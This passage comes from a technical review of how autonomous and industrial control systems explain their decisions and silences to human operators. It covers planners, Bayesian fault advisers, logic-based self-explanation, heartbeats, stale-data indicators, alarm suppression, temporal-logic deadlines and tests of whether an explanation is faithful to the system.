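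Robb and colleagues tested situation awareness with 16 people who had worked on SeeByte's control software and now followed a simulated mission at eight times normal speed. The experimenter paused the mission at set points and asked eight questions in all, such as whether the battery would last until the vehicle reached its recovery point. On average, participants answered 85% correctly. They used the chat for an average of 6.3 answers and the map display for 3.9 (some answers drew on both), even though they knew the map display well and had never used the chat. Those who used the chat more also answered more questions correctly (a correlation of 0.72, after adjusting for how readily people think in diagrams).

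Everyone in this study had both the chat and the map, so the correlation doesn't show that the chat caused the better scores. It is also unclear how well the scores measure awareness. Participants later rated how easy it was to get the information they needed for their answers, which suggests that they could look facts up without already knowing them. A good search tool would produce the same result, though it can still be valuable to an operator who knows what to ask.

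MIRIAM gave suitable answers to 86% of the correctly spelled questions that it was designed to handle, and to 79% of everything participants typed. It failed on questions within its subject when its rules did not cover the wording. One participant complained that it was hard to think of another way to phrase a question, and an operator in a hurry may not have time to try. Another participant found that MIRIAM could report a "general electric fault" but could not explain what that was.

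MIRIAM has also worked with a real vehicle, in a Scottish sea loch. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications for Improved Command* (Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues, 2018) describes trials in which an operator on shore questioned the vehicle as it surveyed the seabed, while a robot boat relayed messages between acoustic and WiFi links. MIRIAM reported the mission's plan and objectives correctly, but the trials exposed faults that simulation had hidden. The simulator had treated vehicles as always available on WiFi, so MIRIAM could not properly handle a vehicle in intermittent contact, and operators most need explanations when contact is poor. The real vehicle's messages also had a different format from the simulated ones, which affected its reported location.

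### Reasons taken from the planner's own calculation

MIRIAM's reasons come from a different source than the vehicle's decisions. A planner that chooses by comparing costs can explain its choice with the same numbers that it used to decide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone has to carry a radio to the missing walker and can take either of two routes. The planner picks the route with the lower cost:

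cost = minutes + 100 × collision risk

| | Minutes | Collision risk | Cost with a risk weight of 100 | Cost with a risk weight of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | 2% | 12 | 10.5 |
| Route B | 8 | 6% | 14 | 9.5 |

The planner chooses A. If the operator asks "Why not B?", the system answers that B would save two minutes but raise the collision risk by four percentage points, which is too much added risk under the planner's current weighting. If w is the weight on risk, A scores 10 + 0.02w and B scores 8 + 0.06w, and the planner chooses the option with the lower score. The scores are equal when w is 50, and below 50 the planner would choose B.

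The answer therefore shows the operator how the planner weighs risk against delay. At a weight of 100, one percentage point of risk counts as much as a minute of delay. An operator who believes the walker is close to death may care much less about losing a drone, and she can now see that the planner's weighting differs from hers. She would learn more if the answer included the value at which the choice changes.

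Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, built a planner that generates answers of this kind. Their example is a robot that has to cross a building quickly without hitting obstacles or intruding on people in private areas. They describe the task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of decisions with uncertain results. The cost of taking action a in state s is a weighted sum:

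C(s, a) = Σ kᵢ × QAᵢ(s, a)

Each QAᵢ is the expected amount of one factor, such as time or collisions, and kᵢ is its weight. The planner looks for the policy (a choice of action for every state) with the lowest expected cost over the whole trip.

There may be a huge number of other plans, so the software selects which to mention by searching for a plan that does better on each quality in turn. For travel time, it sets a limit below the time of the chosen route, gives time very little weight in the objective, and solves the planning problem again. The result is the plan that meets the time limit and does best on the other qualities, so the operator sees a strong alternative to the robot's plan. If no plan does better on a quality, the software reports that the robot's plan is already the best possible on it.

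If the limit requires only a tiny improvement, the rival plan may be almost identical to the chosen one, and the operator may learn nothing from it. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore ask for a larger improvement but let the software accept a smaller one at a penalty. The software then uses a template to explain what the rival would improve, what it would worsen, and that the gain is not worth the loss. In one of their examples, the robot rejects a route that is five minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions would be 0.4 higher.

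This requires much more from the designer than a video and a commentary. She must define which features of each place and movement affect each quality, supply a formula and a descriptive vocabulary for each quality, and set the weights. Some qualities, such as intrusiveness, have no natural unit. A total of 9 would mean nothing to the operator, so the software counts the places where the robot would be "somewhat intrusive" or "very intrusive".

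The software also chooses the alternative routes, which may not include the one an operator has in mind. Sukkerd and colleagues suggest that a user's question could set the limit instead. *Interactive Explanation for Planning-Based Systems* (Zhao and Sukkerd, 2019) describes work in progress that lets people ask "why" and "why not" about specific behaviour.

Sukkerd and colleagues tested their explanations on 99 people recruited online. Each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel, and had to judge whether the robot's plan was the best available at those prices. In half the scenarios it was not, because the robot had planned with different weights. All participants saw the plan on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. About half also saw the explanations, which presented one to three alternative plans.

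The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times as high with explanations (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). The coefficients of their statistical model imply that a typical participant would recognise a good plan 68% of the time without explanations and 89% with them, and a bad plan 44% of the time without and 75% with. Both rates improve, unlike in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues.

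The content of the explanations probably accounts for the difference. A participant who saw a rival plan could use the price list and a calculator to compare its total cost with that of the robot's plan. Without the explanation, she had to check the robot's plan by looking for a better route on the map herself. However, few operators have an exact price for a collision or a minute's delay, so they would find the comparison harder in practice.

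The method can reveal errors in the planner's priorities but not in its facts. Suppose the true collision risk on route A is 5% because a new cable, missing from the drone's map, crosses it. The true cost of A is then 15, and B would be better even with the planner's own weights. The planner would still choose A and give the same answer to "Why not B?" as before.

Software that has learned its behaviour by trial and error may have no such table of costs. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) proposes simulating the consequences of both the learned behaviour and the behaviour the user asked about, from the same starting point. The explanation consists of the situations and outcomes that occur in only one of the simulations. This requires an accurate simulator and a translation of the software's states and actions into concepts the user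 knows.

### Reasons for readings that don't fit together

Plant operators often need to understand the equipment's behaviour more than the software's choices. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) built an advisory system for a simulated formaldehyde plant. In two of their three scenarios, too little nitrogen flows into a tank, the pressure drops, and the tank may eventually implode. The system has to detect the problem, identify the fault and recommend a response.

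It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect variables that affect each other. Each variable has a table with the probability of each of its values, given the values of the variables that point to it. From these tables, the software can calculate how likely any combination of readings is. It then measures how badly a set of readings e₁ to eₙ, together called e, fit together:

conf(e) = log [P(e₁) × … × P(eₙ) / P(e)]

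The numerator is how often the readings would occur together if they were independent, and the denominator is how often they should occur together according to the network. The result is negative for readings that normally occur together. If the combination is rarer than chance would make it, the result is positive and the adviser flags a conflict.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the automatic nitrogen control is on 90% of the time and the flow is low 10% of the time. If these were unrelated, they would coincide 9% of the time. But automatic control normally keeps the flow up, so the network gives the combination a probability of only 2%. The conflict is log(0.09 / 0.02) = log 4.5, or about 1.5.

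The adviser then tries adding a fault to the readings. Suppose a valve fault has a probability of 0.05, and the fault and both readings occur together with a probability of 0.018. The measure becomes log (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.05 / 0.018) = log 0.25, or about −1.4. This is below zero, so the fault resolves the conflict, and the adviser reports it as the explanation.

The calculation is closely related to the probability of the fault h once the readings are known:

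conf(e, h) = conf(e) − log [P(h | e) / P(h)]

In this example, a fault resolves the conflict if the readings make it at least 4.5 times as probable. The readings raise the probability of a valve fault from 5% to 90% (0.018 / 0.02), a factor of 18, so a valve fault resolves the conflict.

A fault can pass this test and still be unlikely. Suppose the probability of a broken flow meter is 0.01, and the probability of a broken flow meter together with both readings is 0.0015. The measure is log 0.6, which is also below zero, but the meter is broken in only 7.5% of cases with both readings. An adviser that stopped at the first fault to pass the test could name the wrong one, so it also needs to compare the faults' probabilities.

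Mietkiewicz and colleagues derived most of the network's tables from the physics of the plant. Pressure, for example, depends on the amount of nitrogen in the tank and the volume it fills. They divided each quantity into intervals. For each pair of amount and volume intervals, they drew 25 values from each, calculated the resulting pressures and counted how many fell into each pressure interval. This lets the network predict dangerous states without records of past accidents.

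To recommend an action, the adviser predicts the next ten minutes in one-minute steps and assigns costs to the possible outcomes, such as about $1 million for an exploding tank. It chooses the action with the best expected result. In the first scenario, it names a control valve failure and recommends switching to manual control with a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A separate program, trained by trial and error, narrows this to 5.6. The adviser uses that program's figure only if it falls within the recommended range.

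In the second scenario, the tank's main nitrogen supply has failed. The adviser cannot at first tell this apart from a valve failure, and it diagnoses a valve failure. Ten seconds later it checks again and finds that the conflict remains, so it changes the diagnosis and recommends the backup supply. The backup takes two minutes to start, and in the meantime the operator should reduce the pump's power to slow the fall in pressure. She sees one explanation replace another, as MIRIAM's viewers did when they received one reason at a time. Showing both faults with their probabilities from the start would have represented the adviser's uncertainty more accurately.

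The conflict measure automates a comparison that ecological interface design leaves to the operator, as in the earlier example of the leaking water tank. The network detects the discrepancy and identifies a cause, but only from the faults its designers included. If a different fault occurs, the conflict may remain positive whichever of those faults the adviser tries. The operator should see that result too, because it means there is a fault the adviser can't identify. The measure also depends on some reading being out of place. If the flow meter sticks at its normal value, no conflict appears until another instrument's reading is inconsistent with it.

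### Reasons for a gap between expectation and behaviour

MIRIAM mostly waits for a question before it explains. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) proposes a general design for systems that could also recognise when an explanation is due. Its four stages are monitor, analyse, build and explain. The software watches the system, its surroundings and possibly the user, looking for a question from the user or for behaviour that differs from what it has observed before. It then works out the causes from a model of the system and presents them in a form that suits the recipient, since an engineer may need details that would confuse a driver.

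In one example, a car approaches roadworks that block the opposite lane. A roadside controller does not let the car pass, although its driver sees a clear road ahead. The explanation is that another car is already coming through the narrow section and that an emergency vehicle has registered to follow it. The driver may not be able to see either vehicle yet.

Blumreiter and colleagues compare two ways to build such an explanation. One is a tree of causes like MIRIAM's. Designers can add it without changing the system, but it covers only events they foresaw. The other is a model that the software can run, made up of rules for how the cars and the controller must respond to each other, with a reason attached to each rule. Running the model forward could also answer questions about the future, such as when the car will be able to pass. If the system does something the model doesn't cover, no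 explanation is available at the time. The software or an expert could add one afterwards, but this helps only if the same thing happens again.

A "why not" question is hard to answer without knowing what the person expected. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2024) presents a method for guessing this in home and office automation. Each rule in these systems consists of conditions and an action, such as turning on a fan when a room is occupied and hotter than 25 °C. When a user points out a device and asks for an explanation, the software looks for the rule that the user most likely expected to take effect.

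The software scores the rules on up to four factors. A rule scores higher if the user created it, if it takes effect often, or if the system has explained it before. When a different action has occurred, the software also compares each rule's conditions with those of the rule that ran. If an air conditioner came on because the room was hot and occupied and it was summer, and the fan rule shares two of those three conditions, its similarity is 2/3. The software picks the rule with the best combination of scores and fills in a template to explain that the air conditioner came on instead of the fan because of those conditions. If nothing happened, the explanation is that the expected action did not occur because its conditions were not met. If an error occurred, the software assumes that the user expected the last rule that ran before the error, and gives the error as the reason.

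These guesses would work poorly in a control room. Engineers usually write the rules there, so knowing who wrote a rule would not help predict what an operator expects. Frequency could also mislead, because a rule that shuts down an overheating pump would score low if it had never taken effect. But an operator who sees a hot pump still running wants to know about that rule. Asking her which action she expected would take a few seconds and avoid the guess.

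In *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems*, Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey (2026) use formal logic to compute why a system's perceived behavior differs from what was expected. In their first example, the control system of a wind park orders a turbine to operate normally, but the turbine adjusts its blades instead. The control system has a simple model of the turbine with three states. The turbine has a more detailed model, along with facts and rules that the control system lacks, such as the wind speed and what to do when it is too high.

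The software writes both models and all these assumptions as logical statements, then uses a solver to check whether they can all be true while the turbine does what the park expects. If they cannot, the solver returns a set of statements that contradict each other. The software removes one of the turbine's assumptions from that set and checks again, repeating until no contradiction remains. The removed assumptions are the explanation. In the example, the software removes the statement that the wind speed is over the limit, and the turbine sends that statement to the park as its reason.

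Several explanations may be equally valid logically. In a second example, a traffic controller tells two vehicles to proceed, but the first one has detected a pedestrian and stops. Dropping either the assumption that there is a pedestrian or the rule that vehicles must stop for pedestrians resolves the contradiction. The software removes assumptions in an order set by weights that the designer assigns, and in this case it reports the pedestrian. The choice is easy here, but an operator who asks why a plant shut down may need to know that a reading crossed a limit, or that someone set the limit too low.

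The calculation also takes time. It took 0.22 seconds for a turbine model with ten states and a sequence of seven steps, and 71.5 seconds with 31 states and 28 steps. Adding vehicles to the traffic example increased the time much less, from 0.07 seconds for one vehicle to 0.6 seconds for ten. Alkhiyami and colleagues consider it infeasible to solve these problems while a system is running, and they plan to store explanations in advance for the problems they expect. That would make the answers fast, but, as with the expert's tree, a surprising event would have no stored explanation.

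An explanation often has to draw on several parts of a system. Winikoff, in *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, imagines an investigator asking a self-driving car why it did not stop before it hit a pedestrian. The car replies that it had another car close behind and could not perform an alternative manoeuvre. The investigator asks about the manoeuvre and eventually learns that the image software had not recognised the pedestrian as human because packages obscured the person.

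Winikoff proposes giving each component its own recorder and its own explainer, with a single interface that passes each question to the right explainer. In the drone search, a question about why Drone 2 classified a shape as a person would go to the explainer for the camera software, while a question about why the drone stopped instead of scanning further would go to the explainer for its rules. Each answer would link to the other components that contributed, so the operator could ask follow-up questions.

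A record of what a component did is enough to answer a "why" question about its action, but a "why not" question also requires information about how the component might have chosen something else. Either the recorder must save the alternatives too, or the explainer must be able to rerun the component under different conditions. Complete records take up a lot of storage, and designers must decide what to keep before anyone knows which question will matter.

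### Putting the answer into words

MIRIAM and the planner of Sukkerd and colleagues first compute the answer and then express it with fixed templates. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues chose templates because customers in the military and the energy industry wanted to avoid variable wording. Herbold and colleagues use a large language model to word the reason, but not to find it. They give the model the pattern and the facts that fill it, and instruct it to produce a grammatical sentence without changing the meaning.

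A language model can also interpret the operator's question, write a query for the system's log, and compose a reply from the entries it retrieves. Engineers call the reply grounded if it is based on those entries rather than on what the model learned in training. For raw sensor data, ordinary software usually has to first reduce thousands of measurements to a few statements, such as that a motor is drawing 18% more power than the drone's speed requires. The language model can then report only what those statements contain.

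Suppose the log shows Drone 4's last position at 14:14, a strong gust at 14:15 and a weak radio signal at 14:16. A reply that lists these three entries is grounded, but one claiming that the gust knocked out the drone's radio is not, because nothing in the log connects the two events. The ungrounded reply could read just as well and still have every time and measurement correct. Software can check a reply's figures against the log, and the interface can show the entries beside the reply. Checking a causal claim requires a model of causes, such as an expert's tree, a Bayesian network or the system's own rules.

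Language models should therefore be most useful at the start and end of the process. MIRIAM failed on wordings that its rules did not cover, and language models handle such wordings well. But their errors can be harder to notice. When MIRIAM could not interpret a question, the operator could often tell, whereas a language model may misread the question and give a fluent, accurate answer to a different one. If the operator asks when Drone 4 last reported progress and the model looks up the drone's last radio signal, she may conclude that the search is on schedule. Showing her how the software interpreted the question would give her a chance to notice the mistake.

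### From an answer to a better decision

*Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, a seminar report (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019), includes a strict definition of an explanation. Information explains something to a group of people only if a typical member comes to understand the matter by processing it. In the report's example, a navigation system's route leaves a motorway because of an accident and rejoins it further on. The log of traffic messages would explain this to an engineer but not to an ordinary driver.

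By this definition, a working prototype shows only that software can produce an answer from its data. Alkhiyami and colleagues showed this with test cases, without operators. MIRIAM's specialists said they understood more, which is closer to the definition but still relies on their own judgement. Mietkiewicz and colleagues went further and had 48 volunteers, mostly students, run the simulated plant with or without the adviser.

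Understanding an answer doesn't guarantee a better decision, since the answer may arrive too late or mislead the operator. Of the trials described here that tested explanations of a system's choices, only Sukkerd and colleagues' measured whether people judged those choices correctly. Their participants worked without time pressure, and the figures in the explanations were always right.

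## How an interface can report that something has not happened

An operator can ask why something has not happened only once she has noticed that it hasn't, and most displays do little to help her notice. Drone 1 has flown half its strip without sending an alert. The empty space on her screen could have any of five causes:

| Cause of the silence | Example in the search | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
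| Nothing happened | The walker is not in Drone 1's strip | A map of the ground covered, and how well |
| The sensor missed it | Trees hid the walker from the camera | A map of the ground the camera could not see |
| The software misjudged it | The detector took him for a rock, or his score fell below the threshold | Low-scoring images, and the detector's miss rate on such ground |
| The system suppressed the alert | The software mutes repeated alerts from the clearing where he is sitting | A list of suppressed alerts |
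| The reporting path is dead | The camera software crashed or the radio failed | A regular signal that the path still works |

Each cause calls for a different response. The operator might move on, send the drone back at another angle, look through the low-scoring images, open the list of muted alerts or bring the drone home. If the screen is blank in all five cases, she can't tell which of these to do.

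Airline crews have encountered several of these kinds of silence. Mumaw (2017), in *Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents*, reviewed 46 accidents and major incidents and found that 17 had no alert for the hazard that led to the event. Eleven events involved low airspeed. In seven of these the aircraft gave no alert, in one the alert malfunctioned, and in three the crew did not notice a purely visual alert. Older ground-proximity systems also failed to detect approaching terrain in some situations.

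The aircraft had airspeed instruments, but many older types had no rule that turned a low reading into an alert, because designers assumed that pilots were watching the speed closely. Boeing's early 737s had no low-airspeed alert, and an audible and visual alert did not arrive until 1989, with the 747-400. Mumaw studied only flights that went wrong, so his figures don't show how often alerting works.

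### How much silence is worth as evidence

Silence from a good detector is evidence that nothing is wrong. Bayes' rule gives its strength, here in the form that Cherubini, Rusconi and colleagues (2013), in *Missing the dog that failed to bark in the nighttime*, use to study absent clues:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | hazard) / P(evidence | no hazard)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the evidence appears when there is a hazard with how often it appears when there isn't. In this invented example, a hazard is present in 1 of every 1,000 periods, and the detector catches 95% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 1% of periods without a hazard.

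The reporting path may also be down 2% of the time, and it then sends nothing whether or not there is a hazard. The system is then silent during 6.9% of hazards (2% + 98% × 5%) and 99.0% of periods without a hazard (2% + 98% × 99%).

| What the operator has to go on | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| An alert | 0.95 / 0.01 = 95 | 8.7% |
| Silence, and the path works | 0.05 / 0.99 = 0.051 | 1 in 19,800 |
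| Silence, and the path may be dead | 0.069 / 0.990 = 0.070 | 1 in 14,300 |
| Silence, and the path is known to be dead | 1 / 1 = 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

Alerts are usually wrong in this example because hazards are so rare. In 1,000 periods there are about ten false alarms and one true one. Silence is very reassuring if the path works, but if the path has failed, silence gives the operator no information and her estimate of the probability of a hazard stays at 1 in 1,000.

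The change from 1 in 19,800 to 1 in 14,300 looks small because it averages two very different situations. In a million periods, 69 hazards pass without an alert: 20 in the 20,000 periods when the path is dead, and 49 in the 980,000 periods when it works. If the interface shows when the path is dead, the operator can check those periods, one in 50, some other way and could catch 29% of the hazards she would otherwise have missed.

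This assumes that the path fails at random, but a fire can burn through the cable that would have carried the alarm. If half of all hazards cut the path, the chance of a hazard after unexplained silence rises to about 1 in 1,900. If the interface shows that the path has just failed, the chance is about 1 in 41, so the loss of contact warrants its own response.

Silence can also be strong evidence of trouble if a report was due. Suppose that healthy drones report on time 98% of the time and drones in trouble only 5% of the time. A missing report then multiplies the odds of trouble by 0.95 / 0.02, or 47.5. Drone 4's silence is about half as strong a warning as an alert from the detector in the table, but nothing on the screen draws attention to the silence.

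### Why people overlook missing cues

People and other animals find it easier to learn that the presence of something predicts an outcome than that its absence does. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect and first observed it in pigeons. Rassin (2023), in *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect*, describes a 1980 experiment in which Newman and colleagues showed people cards with four symbols and asked them to work out what made a card "good". People needed 17.8 cards on average when the answer was that a certain symbol was present, and 62.9 when the answer was that it was absent.

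Rassin's own test found a much smaller difference. He gave 82 students ten puzzles in which they had to work out which symbol predicted a cat. They solved an average of 2.93 of the five puzzles where the clue was a symbol's presence, and 2.52 of the five where it was a symbol's absence. Only 40% of the students did better on the presence puzzles, and 20% did better on the absence puzzles. Rassin printed all ten examples for a puzzle on one page, while Newman's participants saw one card at a time and had to remember the earlier ones. If this partly explains why the two results differ, operators should notice absences more easily on a display that keeps recent history in view. Selecting operators by such a test looks less promising, because when students took it twice, five weeks apart, their scores correlated at only 0.34.

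The effect also appears when people are given the probabilities and only need to apply them. Cherubini and colleagues told 126 students how common each of several letters was in two decks of cards. They then described a card from one of the decks, including which letters were missing from it, and asked which deck it came from. The letters on the card always favored one deck, and the missing letters favored the other. The students mostly chose the deck favored by the letters on the card, even in a version that listed how often each letter was absent. Students who relied more on the letters present tended to be more confident.

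Other researchers have studied the effect with more realistic material. *Out of sight, out of mind* (2012) examined how students use forensic evidence in a case file about a fistfight, and *The Feature Positive Effect Biases Vaccination Information Processing* (Vandeberg, Maas and Eerland, 2024) examined how people process information about vaccines.

Consumer researchers study a related tendency called omission neglect. According to *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, people usually overlook missing information about a product unless something signals the gap. One such signal is a request to rate every attribute, including those the description left out, before judging the product overall. A table with a "last report" field for every drone might work similarly. A general warning can also help. In *Reducing the feature positive effect by alerting people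 to its existence*, Rassin (2014) reduced the effect by telling people that the solution might lie in something absent.

But people can overlook the absence of a problem even when the screen marks it. *Individual differences in strategy use and performance during fault diagnosis* reports three studies in which a total of 279 people looked for the one rusty tank in a network of pipes. The screen marked some pipes "C" for clean water and others "R" for rusty. Clean water in a pipe ruled out every tank upstream of it. In some problems, participants could then identify the rusty tank without further tests, because only one remaining tank could account for all the rusty water. Most participants instead worked back from the rusty water and made little use of the clean readings. An interface could help by greying out the tanks that a clean reading has ruled out.

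Researchers have hardly tested any of this on operators. The participants were mostly students, and the fault-finding task required no expertise. Experience may help, because experts have firmer expectations to compare events with. The decision researcher Gary Klein makes this argument and also recommends an active, curious attitude. Van Gelder (2016) summarises the argument in *Missing Pieces* but found Klein's two articles disappointing.

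The closest test of professionals that Cherubini and colleagues found, a 1981 study of physicians, detected no significant tendency to undervalue absent symptoms. The 1981 researchers were cautious about this result because an absent symptom may often have coincided with a present one that led to the same diagnosis. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes a simulator flight for 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots in which the marker for the descent path to the runway disappeared from the display. Mumaw presented the scenario before analysing the data, so it isn't evidence either way. Experiments in which a car's automation fails silently are closer to an operator's job, but they test how drivers respond to a failure, not whether they learn less from an absent cue than from an equally informative present one.

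### Making silence visible

Designers can avoid much of this problem by adding a signal that marks the absence. Cherubini and colleagues cite visual search research showing that people find an object faster when it has a feature the others lack than when it lacks a feature the others have. If every healthy drone has a green dot and a drone that has lost contact loses its dot, the operator may take a while to spot it. She should find it sooner if it gains a red ring instead.

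A ring of this kind needs a signal to trigger it. Engineers commonly use a heartbeat, a short message that a device sends at fixed intervals to show that it is still working. When the heartbeats stop, the interface marks the path as dead. Without a heartbeat, operators can keep trusting a screen that shows no new alarms after the alarm software has stopped, as they did in Ohio before the 2003 blackout.

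Heartbeats use some of the link's capacity, which matters for underwater vehicles that communicate by sound. They can also cause false alerts. If a drone sends one heartbeat a second and the link randomly loses 5% of them, an interface that reports a fault after a single missed heartbeat will raise a false alert every 20 seconds on average. If it waits for three misses in a row, it will raise one about every two hours and 20 minutes, but the operator will learn of a real failure two seconds later. Radio losses often come in bursts, so a real link may need a longer wait.

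A heartbeat shows only that the part sending it works. Drone 1's radio may keep sending one every second after its camera software has crashed. A better check tests the whole path, for example by feeding a test image of a person into the detector and confirming that an alert reaches the operator's screen. The test alerts need clear labels, and the detector may be unable to examine real images during a test. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) develops guidance for judging whether an interface helps nuclear plant staff detect failures in the instruments, control systems and displays they depend on.

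An old reading can look current unless the interface marks its age. Schneider Electric's *Stale data and error indicators* describes power-monitoring software that puts a yellow border around an object when its data are stale and an orange border when there is a communication, access or configuration error. Operators can change these colours in one of the company's applications, but the change does not carry over to another, so the same fault may appear in two colours.

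The time of the last message is the simplest test of a reading's age, but a stuck sensor can pass it by repeating the same value. *Stale Data Detection*, a software guide, describes a test that counts a reading as stale if it has not changed by a minimum amount within a set period. Engineers choose both numbers for each measurement. A tank whose level really is steady can also count as stale under this test. Small random fluctuations, or noise, help to separate the two cases, because a working sensor rarely gives exactly the same reading for long. Control Global's *Embrace your inner skeptic* notes that some pressure transmitters monitor this noise to detect a blocked connection to the process. Filtering out the noise to make a cleaner graph can therefore hide a sign that the sensor has failed.

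Porathe's remote ship operator has a harder problem because she has to notice that something is missing. When the link drops, the camera and radar images go blank and the ship's symbol disappears from the chart. An interface could keep the symbol at its last known position and show the time since last contact. She would also need to see what the ship will do by itself. In Porathe's examples, a ship in mid-ocean with nothing nearby might hold its course, while one in the English Channel might leave the traffic lane and stop.

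An indicator can show what the control system ordered or what the equipment did. If a valve's indicator lamp shows only the order, operators see no sign of trouble when the valve sticks, which is part of what misled them at Three Mile Island. An interface can reveal this failure by displaying the valve's measured position, or the flow through it, beside the order. In the wind-park example by Alkhiyami and colleagues, a screen that repeated the park's order would show "normal operation" while the turbine was adjusting its blades.

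Measuring the result requires another sensor, which costs money and can fail. If the order and the measurement don't match, either the valve or the sensor may be faulty. They also differ briefly whenever a working valve is moving, so the interface has to allow for that delay.

Control rooms suppress alarms because too many can arrive at once. According to the Electric Power Research Institute's *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003), hundreds often arrive in the first minutes after a nuclear plant shuts down unexpectedly. Software can hide the redundant or irrelevant ones, but then a blank screen may mean only that the software classified an alarm as unimportant.

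The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) compared putting such alarms in a list that operators could open on request with showing them permanently on a separate screen for low-priority alarms. Six professional two-person crews tried both in a full simulator. They preferred the list, because the permanent display held little of use and might distract them, or they might mistake it for the display of important alarms. They did not want the software to delete the alarms, since they used them to confirm what was happening.

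The software cut the number of alarms by up to about 75%, and the operators found no important information among those it removed. But this result covers only 16 scenarios, and the commission warns that designers cannot anticipate every disturbance. Every crew detected and handled the problems, and the alarm designs made little difference to performance, so the main evidence for the list is the operators' preferences. A drawback is that an operator has to decide to open the list when she may have no reason to suspect that it contains anything. A count of hidden alarms on the main screen, broken down by equipment, would give her a reason to check.

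None of these remedies helps if Drone 1's camera never saw the walker. The operator then needs a map that marks the ground the cameras missed, preferably with hatching rather than just an absence of colour. The software can use the drone's position, the camera's angle and a model of the terrain to calculate what a camera saw, but errors in any of these will put the boundary of the marked area in the wrong place.

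A map that distinguishes only searched from unsearched ground can still mislead. Suppose the walker is equally likely to be in a meadow, where the detector finds 95% of people, or in a wood, where it finds 40%. The drones fly over both once and find nobody. Both areas now appear as searched, but if he is in one of them, there is a 92% chance that it is the wood. The map should therefore show how likely the search was to find someone who was there in each area, which requires tests of the detector on similar ground in similar light. If the detector really finds only 70% of people in the meadow, a map based on the 95% figure will lead the operator to stop searching there too soon.

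### Deadlines for expected events

If an event is due by a known time, software can watch for it and report when it is late. Engineers can state the expectation in temporal logic, a notation for rules about when things must happen. The following rule requires that every pump command is followed within 30 seconds by flow above q, where q is the lowest acceptable flow:

□ (pump command → ◇[0, 30 s] flow > q)

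The square means "at every moment", the arrow means "if this, then that", and the diamond with its interval means "at some moment in the next 30 seconds". Together they mean that whenever the control system orders the pump to start, the flow must rise above q within 30 seconds. The software starts a timer at each start command and stops it when the flow passes q. If the timer reaches 30 seconds first, the software alerts the operator that the flow is overdue. While the timer runs, the rule is neither satisfied nor broken, and the interface can show a countdown.

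The rule may check less than the engineer intended. A flow meter stuck above q satisfies it, and so does a flow that passes q for an instant and then stops. The engineer could add that the flow must be below q before the command and stay above it for five seconds afterwards. The rule also never applies if the control system fails to send the command. Detecting that failure requires another rule, for example that a pump command must follow within ten seconds whenever the tank's level falls below a limit.

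Choosing a deadline involves a trade-off. In the next table, which also uses invented figures, the time a healthy pump takes to bring the flow above q is normally distributed, with a mean of 20 seconds and a standard deviation of 4 seconds. Two in every 1,000 starts fail completely.

| Deadline | False "overdue" alerts per 1,000 starts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 105 | 2% |
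| 30 seconds | 6 | 24% |
| 35 seconds | 0.1 | 96% |

All three deadlines catch both failures, but the longest catches them ten seconds later than the shortest. If a pump without flow overheats after a minute, 35 seconds is the best of the three. If it overheats after 32 seconds, the operator may have to accept three false alerts in every four, or the designers could have the pump stop automatically. Actual delays may also have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so engineers should set the deadline from records of real starts, including starts in cold weather or with worn pumps.

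A deadline can also vary with conditions. Drone 4's report is due when the drone reaches the end of its strip, which takes longer in a headwind. If the software recalculates the deadline from the measured wind, it can allow an extra five minutes on a windy day without loosening the deadline on a calm one. The total extension needs a limit, because if the software keeps extending the deadline when the drone is slow, a drone with a failing motor may never become overdue.

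Checking a deadline takes little more than a timer, so the alert can appear as soon as the time runs out. Finding the reason for the delay can take much longer, so the first message about the pump may have to give only the time of the command, the expected flow, and the current meter reading.

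## Tests of whether an explanation is true to the system

The reason given for an alert may be wrong even if the alert is right. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the system's output. Drone 2's report of a person could mislead the operator in three ways, only one of which involves an unfaithful explanation.

An explanation can be faithful even when the report it explains is false. Suppose a drone mistakes a sun-warmed boulder for a person, and the screen gives the real reason for the report, a warm shape 1.7 metres long. The operator knows that boulders warm up in the sun, so this explanation can help her catch the mistake.

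A report can be true even if its explanation is false. Drone 2 has found the walker, but the detector responded to his orange rucksack, while the screen gives a human outline as the reason. The error does no harm this time, but the operator may later believe a report of a person when the drone has found only an abandoned rucksack.

An operator can also misread a faithful explanation of a true report. For example, the screen shows that heat made up 80% of the detector's score, and she takes this to mean that the shape is 80% likely to be a person.

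Researchers can look for false reports and false explanations without involving an operator. They can't find misreadings that way.

### Planting a known cause

Researchers usually test an explanation by creating a fault in one part of the system, for example by altering a sensor's reading. They let the detector raise an alert, then check whether the explanation names the faulty part. They know the right answer because they created the fault.

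This test compares the explanation with the physical cause rather than with the detector's calculation. Suppose an attacker opens a valve, the tank fills, and the detector reacts only to the water level. A faithful explanation would name the level sensor, so it would fail the test. The test therefore suits an operator who needs to find the valve, but not an engineer who wants to know what the detector reacted to.

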